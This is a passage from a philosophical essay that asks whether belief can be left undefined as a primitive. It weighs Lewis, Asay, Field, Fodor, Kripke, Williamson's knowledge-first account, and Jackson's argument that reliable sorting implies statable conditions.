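If Lewis (1983) is right in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, a philosopher can account for belief while leaving B undefined. Lewis was answering Armstrong, who wanted an account of how different things, such as two lumps of gold, can be the same in kind. Lewis agrees that a systematic philosophy must account for this fact, but says it can do so by denying the fact, analysing it, or accepting it as primitive: "Not every account is an analysis!" Denial fails when the fact is one that philosophers shouldn't deny, but a theory that accepts the fact as primitive still includes it.

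Lewis adds that no theory can analyse everything it says about things. Armstrong's theory, for example, says that an electron *instantiates* unit charge, which is a *universal*, or repeatable feature. It leaves instantiating unanalysed, because any analysis would need another unanalysed term.

Lewis still thinks a theory can have too many primitives, or ones that are too mysterious or too complicated. For example, if we replace universals with a basic relation of resemblance, "a resembles b" isn't enough. Lewis says we would need something like "x₁, x₂, … resemble one another and do not likewise resemble any of y₁, y₂, …", where the lists may be infinitely long. We have to weigh this complexity against the drawbacks of other theories.

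Lewis had already argued that belief can be defined, but we can use his standards to judge the view that believing is an irreducible relation. Surely we shouldn't deny that people believe things. Believing isn't complicated as a relation between a person and a proposition. There might be too many primitives if hoping, fearing, doubting and expecting each needed its own. This seems avoidable because, as Hacker notes, people who hope for something must think it possible and in some way good. Perhaps belief and desire would be enough to explain the rest. The remaining worry is that believing would be too mysterious if it were primitive.

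### The example of truth

Truth is a useful comparison because several philosophers have explicitly called it primitive. Asay (2021), in *Primitivism about Truth*, quotes Frege calling truth indefinable and the young G. E. Moore calling it a simple concept. Russell held a similar view for a time. Asay defends one form of primitivism about truth and rejects another.

Asay holds that the concept of truth is primitive. Like Williamson, Asay argues that analysis can't go on for ever, and adds that it can't run in a circle, so some concepts must depend on no others. Asay expects these concepts to be very general and to be used in explaining many others, as truth is in explaining knowledge, assertion and meaning. This argument is better than the regress point alone because it gives some reason to pick out truth, but it is weaker against Strawson, who thinks wide circles are harmless.

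Asay adds an argument inspired by Frege. To think that it is true that the United States and Canada will merge in 2076 is just to think that they will merge in 2076. Asay explains this by supposing that the concept of truth is already part of the structure of every such thought. Any definition of truth would then use the concept it was defining.

There is no parallel argument for belief, because "A boat is coming" and "Oru believes that a boat is coming" are different thoughts, and on the foggy evening only one of them was true. Asay gives belief as an example of something that truth helps to explain, describing it as a mental state that represents things and aims at the truth. Suspicions also fit this description, but a person can still agree that truth is primitive and think that belief is not.

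Asay rejects the further claim that truth is a basic *property*. If it were, "Some penguins live in Australia" would be true because it had this property, not because of the penguins. This objection has less force against a basic relation of believing. Penguins make the sentence true, but seeing a dark shape in the fog only causes Oru to believe that a boat is coming. A basic state can have causes, just as rubbing an object can give it a charge. But if believing were basic, we would have no account of why the shape, the fog and Oru's brain together produce that belief.

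Some critics say that calling a concept primitive makes it mysterious. Asay borrows a reply from the philosopher Trenton Merricks: if primitive concepts were mysterious, the concepts built out of them would be too, and so every concept would be mysterious. That is persuasive about concepts, but it doesn't make the relation of believing any less mysterious, because we may understand the word "believe" perfectly and still wonder how a physical creature can believe anything.

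### Quine, Field and Fodor

W. V. Quine agreed with Brentano that we can't translate talk of belief into talk of physical things. In *Word and Object* (1960), he said that either there is an independent science of intentional phenomena to develop, or talk of such phenomena has no basis in fact. He chose the second. Dennett (1988) recalls in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* that Quine still thought such talk was practically indispensable, but considered it an "essentially dramatic idiom" that we couldn't straightforwardly make into a science.

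Quine's view is close to what Lewis calls denial. If nothing in the world corresponds to Mr Gardner's belief that his wife wants wine, it is hard to see why predictions about what he will bring home succeed so often. An irreducible relation would explain this success, but so would Dennett's real patterns, so the success isn't evidence for the relation.

Hartry Field's paper *Mental Representation* (1978) raises the difficulty for people who, unlike Quine, take belief ascriptions to be literally true. Physicalists hold that everything in the world is physical or consists in what is physical. Propositions have no location and don't reflect light. If believing relates Oru to a proposition, Field argues, a physicalist must be able to explain that relation in physical terms. In an earlier paper he had compared such notions with valence, the number of bonds an atom tends to form. Chemists used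 valence before anybody could explain it in terms of electrons. If it had turned out to have no physical explanation, Field thinks, scientists would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism.

Field responds by dividing the relation into two. Oru believes that a boat is coming if he has an inner sentence that is stored in the belief-like way and means that a boat is coming. Functionalists can then try to explain the storing, while theorists of reference try to explain the meaning. The division makes each problem more manageable but solves neither, and it assumes that people have sentences in their heads.

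Stephen Schiffer replies in *Remnants of Meaning* (1987) that a physicalist doesn't have to reduce belief. "Oru believes that a boat is coming" may be true and impossible to translate into physical terms without "believes" standing for an extra, non-physical relation. The people the word applies to are physical, and nothing more is needed for it to apply to them. But this reply saves physicalism by denying that "believes" stands for a relation. On Schiffer's view it is the *word* that can't be reduced, so his position is closer to the claim that the concept of belief is primitive.

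Fodor's demand is the most general. He predicts that aboutness won't be on the physicists' list and adds that if it is real, "it must be really something else". Boghossian answers that this assumes what Fodor needs to prove, that a property can be real only if it is identical with properties physics recognises or supervenes on them. We can see that something like this holds for some properties. If two acts are alike in every other respect, it can't be that only one of them is wrong, and a person who thinks otherwise doesn't understand the word "wrong". But people can understand the word "believe" and still wonder whether two physically identical people might have different beliefs, so the dependence of belief on physical facts needs some other support. Drink and head injuries provide some, since they alter what people believe, but this shows that belief has physical causes, which someone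 like Reid can accept.

Nobody has found the "something else" either. Suppose a symbol in someone's head means *horse* because horses cause it. In poor light a cow that looks like a horse may cause it too. The symbol should then mean *horse or cow*, so the person hasn't made a mistake. The same problem arose with Karl's "Hund" and a fox. Fodor replies that cows cause the symbol only because horses do, while horses would still cause it even if cows didn't. Boghossian argues that this commits Fodor to a possible situation in which only horses could cause the symbol, and Fodor had criticised rival theories for relying on such situations.

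Other theories appeal to the history of a symbol. Against these, Bealer imagines a being physically just like him that forms by coincidence. It has never interacted with anything, so these theories imply that it has no thoughts. Bealer finds this absurd, because the being could at least be aware that it was in pain. This intuition is easy to share, though someone might reject it because the case is so strange.

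Many philosophers, Davidson among them, respond by accepting that belief supervenes on physical facts while denying that any definition connects the two. Boghossian, whose arguments against Fodor help them, thinks they need to say more. If beliefs supervene on physical facts, each belief must have some physical condition that guarantees it. One of Boghossian's examples is the belief that Lully was a better composer than Purcell. He thinks that until someone explains why a certain arrangement of molecules should guarantee this belief, the dependence is mysterious and we have no right to believe in it. That is probably too strict, since people knew that willow bark relieved pain long before they knew why. But the critics of reduction still need an explanation, and it is hard to see where they will find one.

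### Kripke's sceptic

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who asks what fact about you makes it true that you mean addition by "plus". Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 plus 57. You say 125. The sceptic suggests that in the past you meant *quus*, which gives the same answers as plus when both numbers are smaller than 57 and otherwise gives 5. All your past sums fit both functions, so they don't show which one you meant.

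The fact that you would have answered 125 to 68 + 57 doesn't establish that you meant addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives three reasons. First, your dispositions are finite, and some numbers are too large for you ever to add, so you might have meant something that differs from addition only for those numbers. Second, many people make systematic mistakes. Somebody who regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5 may still mean plus, but if her dispositions settled what she meant, 10 would be the right answer. Third, her dispositions determine only what she *will* say, while what she means also determines what she *ought* to say.

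The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) extends the problem to belief. If Octavia believes that 68 plus 57 is 125, something must make this a belief about plus rather than quus. Kripke considers the natural answer that this is simply a basic fact about her, but thinks it is desperate because it leaves the basic state completely mysterious. The state isn't a feeling, yet people usually know straight away what they mean. It is also unclear how a state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums.

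In a later paper, Boghossian says he thinks Kripke has shown only that facts about content can't be reduced to natural facts, not that there are no such facts. If people do mean plus, and none of the reductions works, then their meaning plus doesn't consist in anything simpler. *Rule-Following and the Irreducibility of Intentional States* uses Kripke similarly against the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who thinks that believing something can be defined functionally but feeling pain cannot.

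Self-knowledge is also a puzzle for those who want to reduce belief to dispositions. When Harry is asked what he thinks of plaid ties, he answers at once, without predicting how he would behave in a shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Crispin Wright, who asks how we can have such authority about states that resemble dispositions. So Kripke's complaint about self-knowledge counts against dispositional accounts as well as the primitive state. His worry about infinitely many sums is harder to answer, and Boghossian thinks philosophers have tended to underestimate how mysterious intentionality is.

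Even if Boghossian is right, this argument is about what Octavia believes. If she had hoped that 68 plus 57 was 125, we would have the same trouble saying why her hope was about plus. So facts about content might be irreducible even if the difference between believing and hoping could be defined functionally.

### Four tests for a primitive

We can ask four things about the notion of believing: whether people grasp it without a definition, whether it helps explain things, whether it has known links to other notions, and whether we can understand how believing depends on physical facts.

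People use the notion of belief well without defining it. As the example of gold showed, this tells us little about whether the relation is primitive, though Reid would take it to settle the matter.

The notion of belief also explains a great deal. For example, we can say that Oru went to the jetty because he believed that a boat was coming. Asay thinks we should judge a primitive concept by what it lets us explain, and by that measure belief is a strong candidate. The irreducible *relation* does worse. If nerves and muscles fully account for the movement of Oru's legs, a relation that consists in nothing physical seems to have no part in causing it. Kim is well known for this argument. One could reply that Oru's nerves explain how his legs moved and his belief explains why he went to the jetty. That seems right, but it is just as true if his belief is a functional state.

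Hacker lists many links between belief and other concepts. To be surprised by something, a person must usually have believed or assumed that it wasn't so. A person who feels sure of something believes it, though people can believe things without feeling sure. These links answer the complaint that there is nothing to say about a primitive. But the more of them we can state, the more material there is for Lewis's method, which would turn them into a definition. To resist this, a primitivist has to show that the links can't be stated fully, or that together they still fail to pick out belief.

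We understand only part of how believing depends on physical facts. If Oru shuts his eyes, he won't see the tree, so he won't mistake it for a boat. But we don't understand why a particular state of his brain should be a belief about boats, and saying that the relation is basic rules out the most obvious sort of explanation. Physicists can at least state exact laws that connect charge to other physical quantities, but nobody has found laws like that for belief.

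McGinn suggests that we might be unable to understand the dependence because we don't know what belief is. On his view, "belief" names a state that we reasonably think exists and that we know by its symptoms, such as feelings of conviction and a readiness to assent, which are not the state itself. If a scientist rigged somebody up to assent to sentences, that person would have the symptom without the belief. When we look inward for the belief, we find nothing definite. McGinn doesn't think that having a primitive concept of belief explains our ignorance, because our concept of pain may also be primitive, and we know very well what pain is.

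The possibility that belief has a nature we don't know is a serious alternative to the view that it is an irreducible relation, since someone who doesn't know the nature of a thing can't be sure that it is basic. A goldsmith who knew only that gold was yellow, heavy and soft would have been rash to conclude that it wasn't made of anything more basic. McGinn doubts that we will ever discover the nature of belief, and thinks that knowing about the brain or its computations wouldn't tell us what belief is in the ordinary sense. But his argument depends on there being more to belief than its symptoms. Schwitzgebel and Dennett would say that if we look past the dispositions and find nothing, there may be nothing more to find.

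## The view that belief is explained by knowledge

We can agree that some notion in this area must go undefined but think it shouldn't be belief. Williamson leaves knowledge undefined and explains belief in terms of it, reversing the usual order, in which knowledge is belief with something added.

### Looking for the missing ingredient

People can believe something true without knowing it. Williamson's *Knowledge and belief* (2015) gives the example of Larry, who irrationally believes that San Francisco is the capital of California and concludes that the capital's name begins with "S". He is right, because the capital is Sacramento, but he doesn't know it. A once popular definition excludes cases like Larry's by saying that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified, or reasonable.

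In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases in which people meet all three conditions and still don't know. Williamson's example is Barry, the victim of a hoax. His teacher says that San Francisco is the capital, everyone he asks agrees, and his classmates have hacked his computer to hide websites that say otherwise. Barry has good reason to believe that the capital's name begins with "S", and it does, but he doesn't know this any more than Larry does.

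The obvious repair is to require that the belief not rest on a false one. Ichikawa and Jenkins (2015) recount in *On Putting Knowledge ‘First’* how philosophers then found cases with no false step. In the best known, a driver looks at the only real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. He believes he is looking at a barn, but he would have believed the same in front of any of the fakes, so he doesn't seem to know it. Alvin Goldman had proposed that the fact must cause the belief, but the driver's belief meets this condition because a real barn causes it.

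In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a recipe for constructing counterexamples to definitions of knowledge. Suppose someone defines knowledge as justified true belief plus a condition X that a false belief can also meet. Zagzebski starts with a justified belief that meets X but is false, then changes the story so that the belief turns out to be true by luck. The believer now meets every condition in the definition but still doesn't know.

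Williamson concludes from this record that the search for a definition of knowledge is a "degenerating research programme". He also argues that philosophers never had a good reason to expect one. Knowing something may require believing it, but a necessary condition need not be an ingredient, as the example of red and coloured showed. It need not even be the more basic notion. Your parents are necessarily your ancestors, but we explain what an ancestor is by a chain of parents.

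Williamson adds that if some very complicated definition of knowledge did survive, we would have to wonder why people care so much about it. This argument is weaker, since people care a great deal about citizenship even though its conditions can be very untidy.

Williamson doesn't define knowledge, but he does say what it is like. A person can see that it is raining only if it is raining, and can remember that it was raining only if it was. Williamson calls attitudes that people can have only to truths *factive*, and proposes that knowing is the most general factive state of mind. Anyone who sees or remembers that something is so thereby knows it, much as anything red or green is coloured. This account doesn't mention belief, so Williamson can use it to explain belief without circularity.

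### Botched knowing

Williamson describes mere believing as "a kind of botched knowing". In *Knowledge First* (Williamson, 2014), he says that beliefs are the products of faculties, such as perception and memory, whose function is to produce knowledge. When all goes well, the belief is knowledge, but when something goes wrong, it is only a belief, though it may still happen to be true. On this view, believing is related to knowing as trying is to doing. For example, when Oru looks out to sea on a clear evening, he knows that a boat is coming, but when he does the same in fog, he only believes it.

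We might turn this into a definition by saying that to believe something is to have an attitude to it that you can't tell apart from knowing it. Williamson rejects this definition because of two counterexamples. An animal that has no notion of knowledge, and merely wants there to be food nearby, can't tell its attitude apart from knowing, so the definition wrongly implies that it believes there is food nearby. A woman who consciously takes a leap of faith believes that there is a god but is aware that she doesn't know it, so the definition wrongly implies that she doesn't believe it.

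Williamson proposes that to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it. People rely on what they know when they decide what to do. On this view, the woman believes that there is a god because she acts on that premise, perhaps by leaving her job to become a missionary, whereas the hungry animal doesn't act on the premise that there is food nearby.

The proposal also separates belief from confidence. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, imagines Lottie, who has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She knows that her ticket's chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose. If it wins, she has not been mistaken about anything, because the premise she relied on was about the chances and was true. Byrne (2021), who also favours explaining belief through knowledge, notes in *Concepts,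 Belief, and Perception* that being half-confident that a coin will land heads never amounts to knowledge, "botched or otherwise".

This view also makes it easier to distinguish belief from suspicion, which several other accounts failed to do. A detective who merely suspects the butler keeps questioning the cook, but she would stop if she treated the butler's guilt as something she knew.

But the woman who takes a leap of faith treats her belief as knowledge only in some ways. She won't tell a doubter that she knows there is a god, and she may go on looking for evidence. If only reliance matters, the words "as if one knew" seem to add little. We could say that believing something is being disposed to rely on it when deciding what to do, and a functionalist could accept that without mentioning knowledge.

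Williamson denies that all reliance is belief. Engineers rely on Newton's mechanics although they know that it is strictly false. He says that they treat it at arm's length, and that if it turned out to be true after all, they couldn't claim to have known it all along. But if there turned out to be a god, the woman couldn't claim to have known that all along either. It is better to distinguish the cases by what people rely on. The engineers really rely on Newton's theory being close enough, whereas she relies on there being a god. This distinction works, but it doesn't use the notion of knowledge.

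McGlynn (2014), in *Knowledge First?*, points out that philosophers more often use knowledge to characterise belief indirectly. They say that knowledge is the standard or aim of belief, and that an attitude is a belief partly because it has this standard. On this view, the woman's belief falls short of the standard but is still a belief, as a bad move in chess is still a move. Hope has no such standard, since nobody would criticise a farmer for hoping for rain without knowing it will come.

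Williamson says that a full and exact analysis of belief in terms of knowledge is "too much to expect". His account is therefore an elucidation, but not of Strawson's kind, because Strawson allows circular explanations and Williamson uses knowledge to explain belief but not the reverse. His account gives no informative conditions for belief, so the concept of belief could be primitive even if he is right.

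### Knowledge as the typical case

The 2020 paper also makes a suggestion closer to the comparison with games. When we judge whether somebody believes something, we may compare their attitude with a typical case of believing, and typical cases include cases of knowing. For example, people most often come to believe that it is raining by seeing that it is. The word "believe" would then work rather as Rosch thought "furniture" does.

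Williamson uses this to answer an objection from John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre, who argue that the ordinary notion of belief is very weak. Asked at the start of the season which team he believes will win the league, a fan may say "Liverpool" even though he gives them less than an even chance. He doesn't treat a Liverpool victory as something he knows. Williamson compares this to calling a reddish-yellow apple "the red one", which we may do if the other apples in the bowl are green, but not if they are bright red. Similarly, the fan's attitude to a Liverpool victory is closer to knowing than his attitude to any other result. But if we just ask whether he believes that Liverpool will win, the natural answer is no.

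This is plausible, but Williamson warns that comparing cases in this way is only a rule of thumb for applying the word and does not give its meaning. McGinn's objection to family resemblance also applies, since we still need to say which resemblances to knowing matter, and Williamson describes only one, reliance, in detail.

### If knowledge, why not belief?

The failure of past definitions seems to support leaving belief and knowledge undefined equally. Attempts to define belief by assent or betting failed, as did the attempt to define knowledge as justified true belief, and functionalists have mostly not written out their definitions of belief. Williamson's general reasons for not expecting definitions apply to both notions.

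Williamson concedes most of this. In *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson, 2022), he recalls that he never expected words such as "know", "cause" and "mean" to have analyses. Since this would be so common, he says, it "did not make knowledge primary". He came to put knowledge first because it seemed to be what he needed to explain other things. This is the right standard, and it means that a defender of belief must also show what belief explains. (He also cites evidence that children understand ignorance before they understand error.)

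Williamson gives the example of a reporter who knocks on a politician's door. If she knows that he is at home, she will probably keep knocking longer than if she merely has a true belief that he is. Part of the difference may be that she is surer when she knows, which would be a fact about her belief. But suppose she is equally sure in both cases, and when she merely has a true belief, her only evidence is that she saw the politician's brother at the window and mistook him for the politician. When the brother comes out, she realises her mistake and goes home, although the politician is upstairs. Her belief was true, but it was easier to overturn than knowledge would have been, so knowledge seems to help explain what people do over time.

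Radical interpretation is another example. Davidson's interpreter tries to interpret a speaker so that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. Williamson thinks she should instead interpret the speaker as *knowing* as much as possible. Suppose one translation of Oru's words gives him the belief that there is a ship behind the headland. There is one, but he has no way of detecting it. On Williamson's view, the truth of that belief is no reason to prefer the translation.

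However, knowledge can't explain why Oru went to the jetty in the fog, because no boat was coming. His belief that one was coming explains it, and the same belief explains why he goes there on clear evenings. Williamson replies that Oru acts *as if* he knew a boat was coming, and that we understand such cases as deviations from the normal one. That may be so, but belief has the advantage of giving one explanation for both cases.

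In *Belief and Knowledge*, which summarises part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers argues that cognitive science has no place for knowledge as a distinct kind of mental state. Psychologists explain what people see and remember in terms of processes that work on representations. These processes are generally reliable, but whether a particular representation is correct depends on something outside it. Williamson usually answers that belief depends on the world too. A pilot over the Atlantic and his exact duplicate over a similar ocean on a distant planet have the same things going on in their heads, but their beliefs are about different oceans. Carruthers could accept this and still say that the world's fixing what a belief is about is different from its making the belief true.

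Carruthers's argument doesn't much help the case that belief is primitive. He thinks that a juror who weighs the evidence and decides that the defendant is guilty often ends up with an intention to think and act as if he is guilty, rather than a belief. If Carruthers is right, the ordinary word "belief" doesn't pick out a single kind of state either. He also says that his argument is about the state of knowing and not the concept of knowledge, though he doubts that the concept of knowledge comes before the concept of belief.

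Calling knowledge "first" can be a claim about the world or about the concept of knowledge. Ichikawa and Jenkins think that people on both sides too often run these claims together, and they argue that no one has shown how to get from either claim to the other. We might detect knowledge by way of belief, as doctors detect measles by its rash, without belief being a part of knowledge. The concept of belief might also contain the concept of knowledge even though people believe many things they don't know, just as the concept of counterfeit money contains the concept of money even though counterfeit money isn't money.

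### Why knowing implies believing

The usual analyses of knowledge easily explain why people believe whatever they know, because they make belief a part of knowledge. Someone who leaves belief undefined can say this too, but will then have to identify the other parts. If she also leaves knowledge undefined, she has two primitives and has to explain why nobody can know something without believing it.

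On Williamson's account, people who know something will normally treat it as something they know, and so believe it. The word "normally" allows for unclear cases, such as his example of an examinee who gives 1415 as the date of Agincourt because she remembers it from lessons she has forgotten, though she thinks she is guessing. She is hardly disposed to rely on her answer, and he says it is unclear both whether she knows the date and whether she believes it.

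Williamson has a clever argument about a similar case. Kerry once read a good history of China, and Terry read a bad one. Both have forgotten the books, and in a quiz both give answers that come from them but seem to them to be guesses. Terry's answers are wrong, so he can't know them, and the best we can say is that he unconsciously believes them. Kerry is just as sincere, so she must unconsciously believe hers, though we might want to say that she knows them without believing them. This is convincing, but it relies on a state that Kerry and Terry share whether or not they are right, and philosophers who put belief first take belief to be just such a state.

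Neither knowledge nor belief may be more basic than the other. Fodor's view that concepts expressed by single words have no parts would imply that neither concept contains the other. Williamson shows how one could still entail the other. A person can learn either "crimson" or "red" from samples without knowing the other word, yet anyone who has both concepts can work out that whatever is crimson is red.

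With colours, we can see why this is so. Shades form a range, and the crimson part lies well inside the red part. It is harder to say what range knowing and believing belong to. It can't be a range of confidence, because Lottie is almost fully confident that her ticket will lose, yet neither believes nor knows that it will. A range of readiness to rely on something is more promising, but if Kerry knows her answers, she knows things that she is hardly ready to rely on.

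## Whether reliable recognition implies statable conditions

People are good at recognising beliefs, and someone like Reid takes this to show that the notion needs no definition. Frank Jackson draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), arguing that when people sort things reliably, the things they group together must have something in common, even if nobody has said what it is. If he is right, the comparison with games counts against the idea that belief has no conditions, because people sort games reliably too.

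### From sorting to a pattern

Stich and Weinberg (2001), in *Jackson's Empirical Assumptions*, quote Jackson's premise that the way we classify things is not random and "not a miracle". He concludes that there are patterns behind it, which may be hard to find but "must be there to be found". Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give a fuller version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

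1. People learn the word "game" from a limited number of examples.
2. Afterwards they can usually say whether an activity they have never come across is a game, or that it is a borderline case.
3. The best explanation is that they have picked up on something that games have in common, though it may be very complicated.

If reliable recognition implies statable conditions, somebody could in principle describe what games have in common, and the description would give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a game.

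Family resemblance doesn't block this argument. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains why with a simple case. Suppose there are only four games, G1 to G4. G1 and G2 share the feature F1, G2 and G3 share F2, and G3 and G4 share F3. No feature is common to all four, but every game has F1, F2 or F3. The philosopher Renford Bambrough had illustrated family resemblance with five objects and five features, where each object has four of the features and lacks a different one. No feature is common to all five objects, but if nothing else has at least four of the features, having at least four defines the group.

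People can follow grammatical rules without being able to state them. English speakers accept "She looked up the number" and "She looked it up", but not "She looked up it". Few could say why, though a linguist can explain that with verbs like "look up", a pronoun has to come before "up". Speakers followed this rule for centuries without being taught it, so our failure to state a rule for "game" or "belief" is poor evidence that there isn't one.

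But linguists have never written a complete grammar of English, and the rules they have written use words such as "noun" and "verb". Nobody could find out what nouns have in common by studying recordings of them. Linguists identify nouns largely by where they can go in a sentence relative to other kinds of word, which is rather like how Lewis defines belief and desire together. The example of grammar therefore gives some hope of defining belief by its relations to other states, but little hope of defining it in terms of nerve cells.

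### A program that sorts games

Suppose engineers train a program on thousands of short descriptions of activities, which people have labelled as games or not. The program turns each description into a list of numbers, combines them using a million numerical weights, and prints "game" if the result is above zero. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels. The program then correctly classifies patience as a game and weddings as not games, though neither was among its examples.

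The program prints "game" for a description d if and only if f(d) > 0, where f is the calculation that the weights determine. This condition is exact, so in this sense Jackson must be right that a reliable sorter implies conditions. But printed at 500 to a page, the weights would fill two thousand pages. Smith, who knows nothing about games, could work through the pages with a pencil and eventually conclude that patience is a game. The conditions are even informative, strictly speaking, since he can apply them without having the notion of a game. But they wouldn't help him understand why patience is a game and a wedding isn't, or invent a game of his own. Suits's definition would help him do both.

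A person who says that a notion has no definition might mean that no conditions exist, that conditions exist but nobody can state them, or that any conditions we could state would explain nothing and so not be worth stating. The third is true of the program's conditions.

The conditions in the formula f are also conditions for getting a certain answer from the program, not for being a game. If the program classifies a siege as a game because somebody described it in a jolly tone, f includes that mistake. People's brains presumably also follow some regular process, which produces their mistakes as well as their correct answers. We can't exclude the mistakes by asking what people would call a game when they aren't mistaken, since that means asking what they would call a game when it *is* one. Jackson could reply that people also correct one another, and that their corrections are no more random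 than their first answers. That seems fair, but it makes the pattern even harder to write down.

A similar program for belief would have to determine, for any person and any proposition, whether that person believes it. We could probably train one on descriptions such as "Harry winced at the plaid tie and hid it from his aunt". But "winced" and "hid" already describe Harry as someone with feelings and purposes. If the descriptions gave only the positions of his limbs, the task would be much harder, and it is less obvious that there would be any pattern to find.

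### A list nobody could write

Jackson has another argument, which doesn't depend on how well anyone sorts cases. Brandom quotes and attacks it in his university course notes, *Jackson—Week 6* (2006). Jackson applies it to moral words, but it works equally well for belief if what people believe supervenes on physical facts.

Take every possible situation in which Oru believes that a boat is coming. Write a complete physical description of each, and call these D₁, D₂ and so on. Then join them into one enormous description:

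D = D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …

If Oru believes that a boat is coming, one of these descriptions is true, so D is true. Conversely, if D is true, Oru's situation is physically identical to one in which he has the belief. By supervenience, physically identical situations can't differ in what people believe, so he has the belief here too. Oru therefore believes that a boat is coming if and only if D is true.

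Given supervenience, this proves that conditions exist, but not that anybody could state them. Brandom points out that there may be too many possible situations to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, since a particle might be at any point along a line. The universe doesn't contain enough particles to write D down. Jackson accepts that D may have to be infinitely long. D would also be useless as a definition, because to compile the list we would already have to know which situations are ones where Oru has the belief.

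The argument from sorting seems to support a stronger conclusion than this. People have finite brains and learn from finitely many examples, so they can't have learned an infinite list. If they are following a pattern, it should have a finite description, even if that description is as long and uninformative as the program's weights.

### Sorting by remembered examples

Stich and Weinberg agree that there is an explanation for how we classify things, but they doubt that anything like a theory guides us. On one psychological account, people remember particular examples of games in detail, and count something new as a game if it is similar enough to one of them. Stich and Weinberg find a more complicated version more plausible, in which a person's recent experiences affect which examples come to mind and how similar the new thing has to be. The same person could then classify the same thing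 differently on two occasions. They suggest that judgements about knowledge and free action may work like this. They argue that a set of remembered examples isn't a theory, because it can't be true or false and nothing follows from it.

Tsu uses other research to make a similar point. Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins, which suggests that they have learned the typical features of birds rather than the features all birds share. John Horty thinks that having a concept involves knowing generalisations that allow exceptions. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, but will withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

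These are plausible accounts of how people sort things, but they leave open whether the things have something in common. Birds, for example, share an ancestry and have feathers. A person who sorts by remembered examples is still following conditions of a kind. If we knew all the stored examples, how he measures similarity, and how much similarity he requires, we could write down exactly what he will call a game. It is a bigger problem for Jackson if the person's recent experiences affect his answer, because the conditions then have to mention those experiences, and the pattern is in him and not in the games.

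### No shape from outside

John McDowell questions whether the things we recognise have to share a pattern at all. He is mainly concerned with moral words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* calls it an open question how far the philosophy of language and epistemology can draw on the debate in ethics. But his point applies wherever one kind of fact supervenes on another, as cruelty does on what people do and feel. He says that however many cruel acts we list without using words like "cruel", the terms we used may give us no way to group just those acts together. We may have to understand the word "cruel" to understand why they belong together.

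Philosophers call this idea *shapelessness*. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes an illustration by Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt, or forget a friend when sending party invitations, but it isn't cruel to cause pain during a spinal tap. Little thinks we can't say what the cruel acts have in common without using the notion of cruelty. Tsu imagines a Chinese man who dances in colourful clothes for his elderly parents. People who share his culture see this as an act of piety towards them. An outsider could watch several performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why anyone calls them piety.

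Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that words apply to things because of what the things are like. If we hear that somebody broke a promise, we may think she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she did it to save a life, and change them back if we learn that many more people died as a result. If the acts we call right had nothing in common except that we call them right, it would be incredible that we apply the word so consistently.

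Tsu answers with the example of jade, a word people use for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different structures and chemical compositions. All jade is either jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu thinks this is a trivial thing to have in common. It doesn't seem trivial here, because a customs officer with the right instruments could use it to decide what counts as jade, though it doesn't explain how two different minerals came to share a name. A list is a poor definition when it is endless or when nobody can tell what belongs on it next, but this list has only two items.

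Examples like these don't settle the dispute. As Väyrynen notes, McDowell argues only that supervenience doesn't rule out cruelty being shapeless. Showing that the pattern is too complicated for people to grasp wouldn't prove that it is shapeless, since a very complicated shape is still a shape. McDowell should also accept that conditions exist in Jackson's thin sense, as an endless list, but he can deny that the items on the list resemble one another in any way that somebody outside the practice could see.

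McDowell then has to explain how people with finite brains agree about new cases. He answers that they share interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what, so they naturally go on in the same way. This is a good answer, but a finite description of what they are doing could still exist. It would have to include the people as well as the acts.

Väyrynen suggests that shapelessness may be common and that, for all anyone knows, "belief" has no shape in non-psychological terms. When Rudolfo the alien and Oru both believe that it is raining, they might have nothing physical in common except that the stuff inside each of them supports the same pattern of causes and effects. Functionalists have always expected this, so an objection to Lewis's definition would have to show that beliefs lack a shape even when we describe them by their causes and effects.

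### What games have in common

Bambrough thought, and McGinn also suggested, that what games have in common is that they are games. Hommen defends this as a good reading of Wittgenstein. Poker and buying shares both involve real money, and Monopoly doesn't, yet poker and Monopoly are games and buying shares isn't. Hommen says that poker players use money in a *playful* way, so the resemblance between poker and share dealing is only apparent. We have to see that poker is a game before we can see which of its features matter. Similarly, a mark in a drawing counts as an eye only if we see the drawing as a face.

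On this reading, people who understand the word "game" tacitly know a principle that determines what it applies to. Their knowledge consists in being able to use the word, and the only way to express it is to say that games are games. In grammar, by contrast, a linguist can state the rule that speakers follow.

Bambrough's view exposes a gap in the argument from sorting. He can agree that people learn from a few examples and go on to new cases because they have picked up on something that all games share. It doesn't follow that we can describe this common feature in other words. That conclusion requires the further premise that being a game depends on more basic features in a way that finite learners could follow. The premise is plausible, since a child sees people moving cards and balls about and somehow works out that they are playing. Hommen says that speakers become acquainted with the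 essence of games by learning the word, but this doesn't explain how they do it.

The features we associate with belief, such as sincere assent, often can't be explained without mentioning belief. But Lewis's method allows for this dependence, and Suits explained what it is to play a game without assuming that we can already recognise one.

### Rationality without rules

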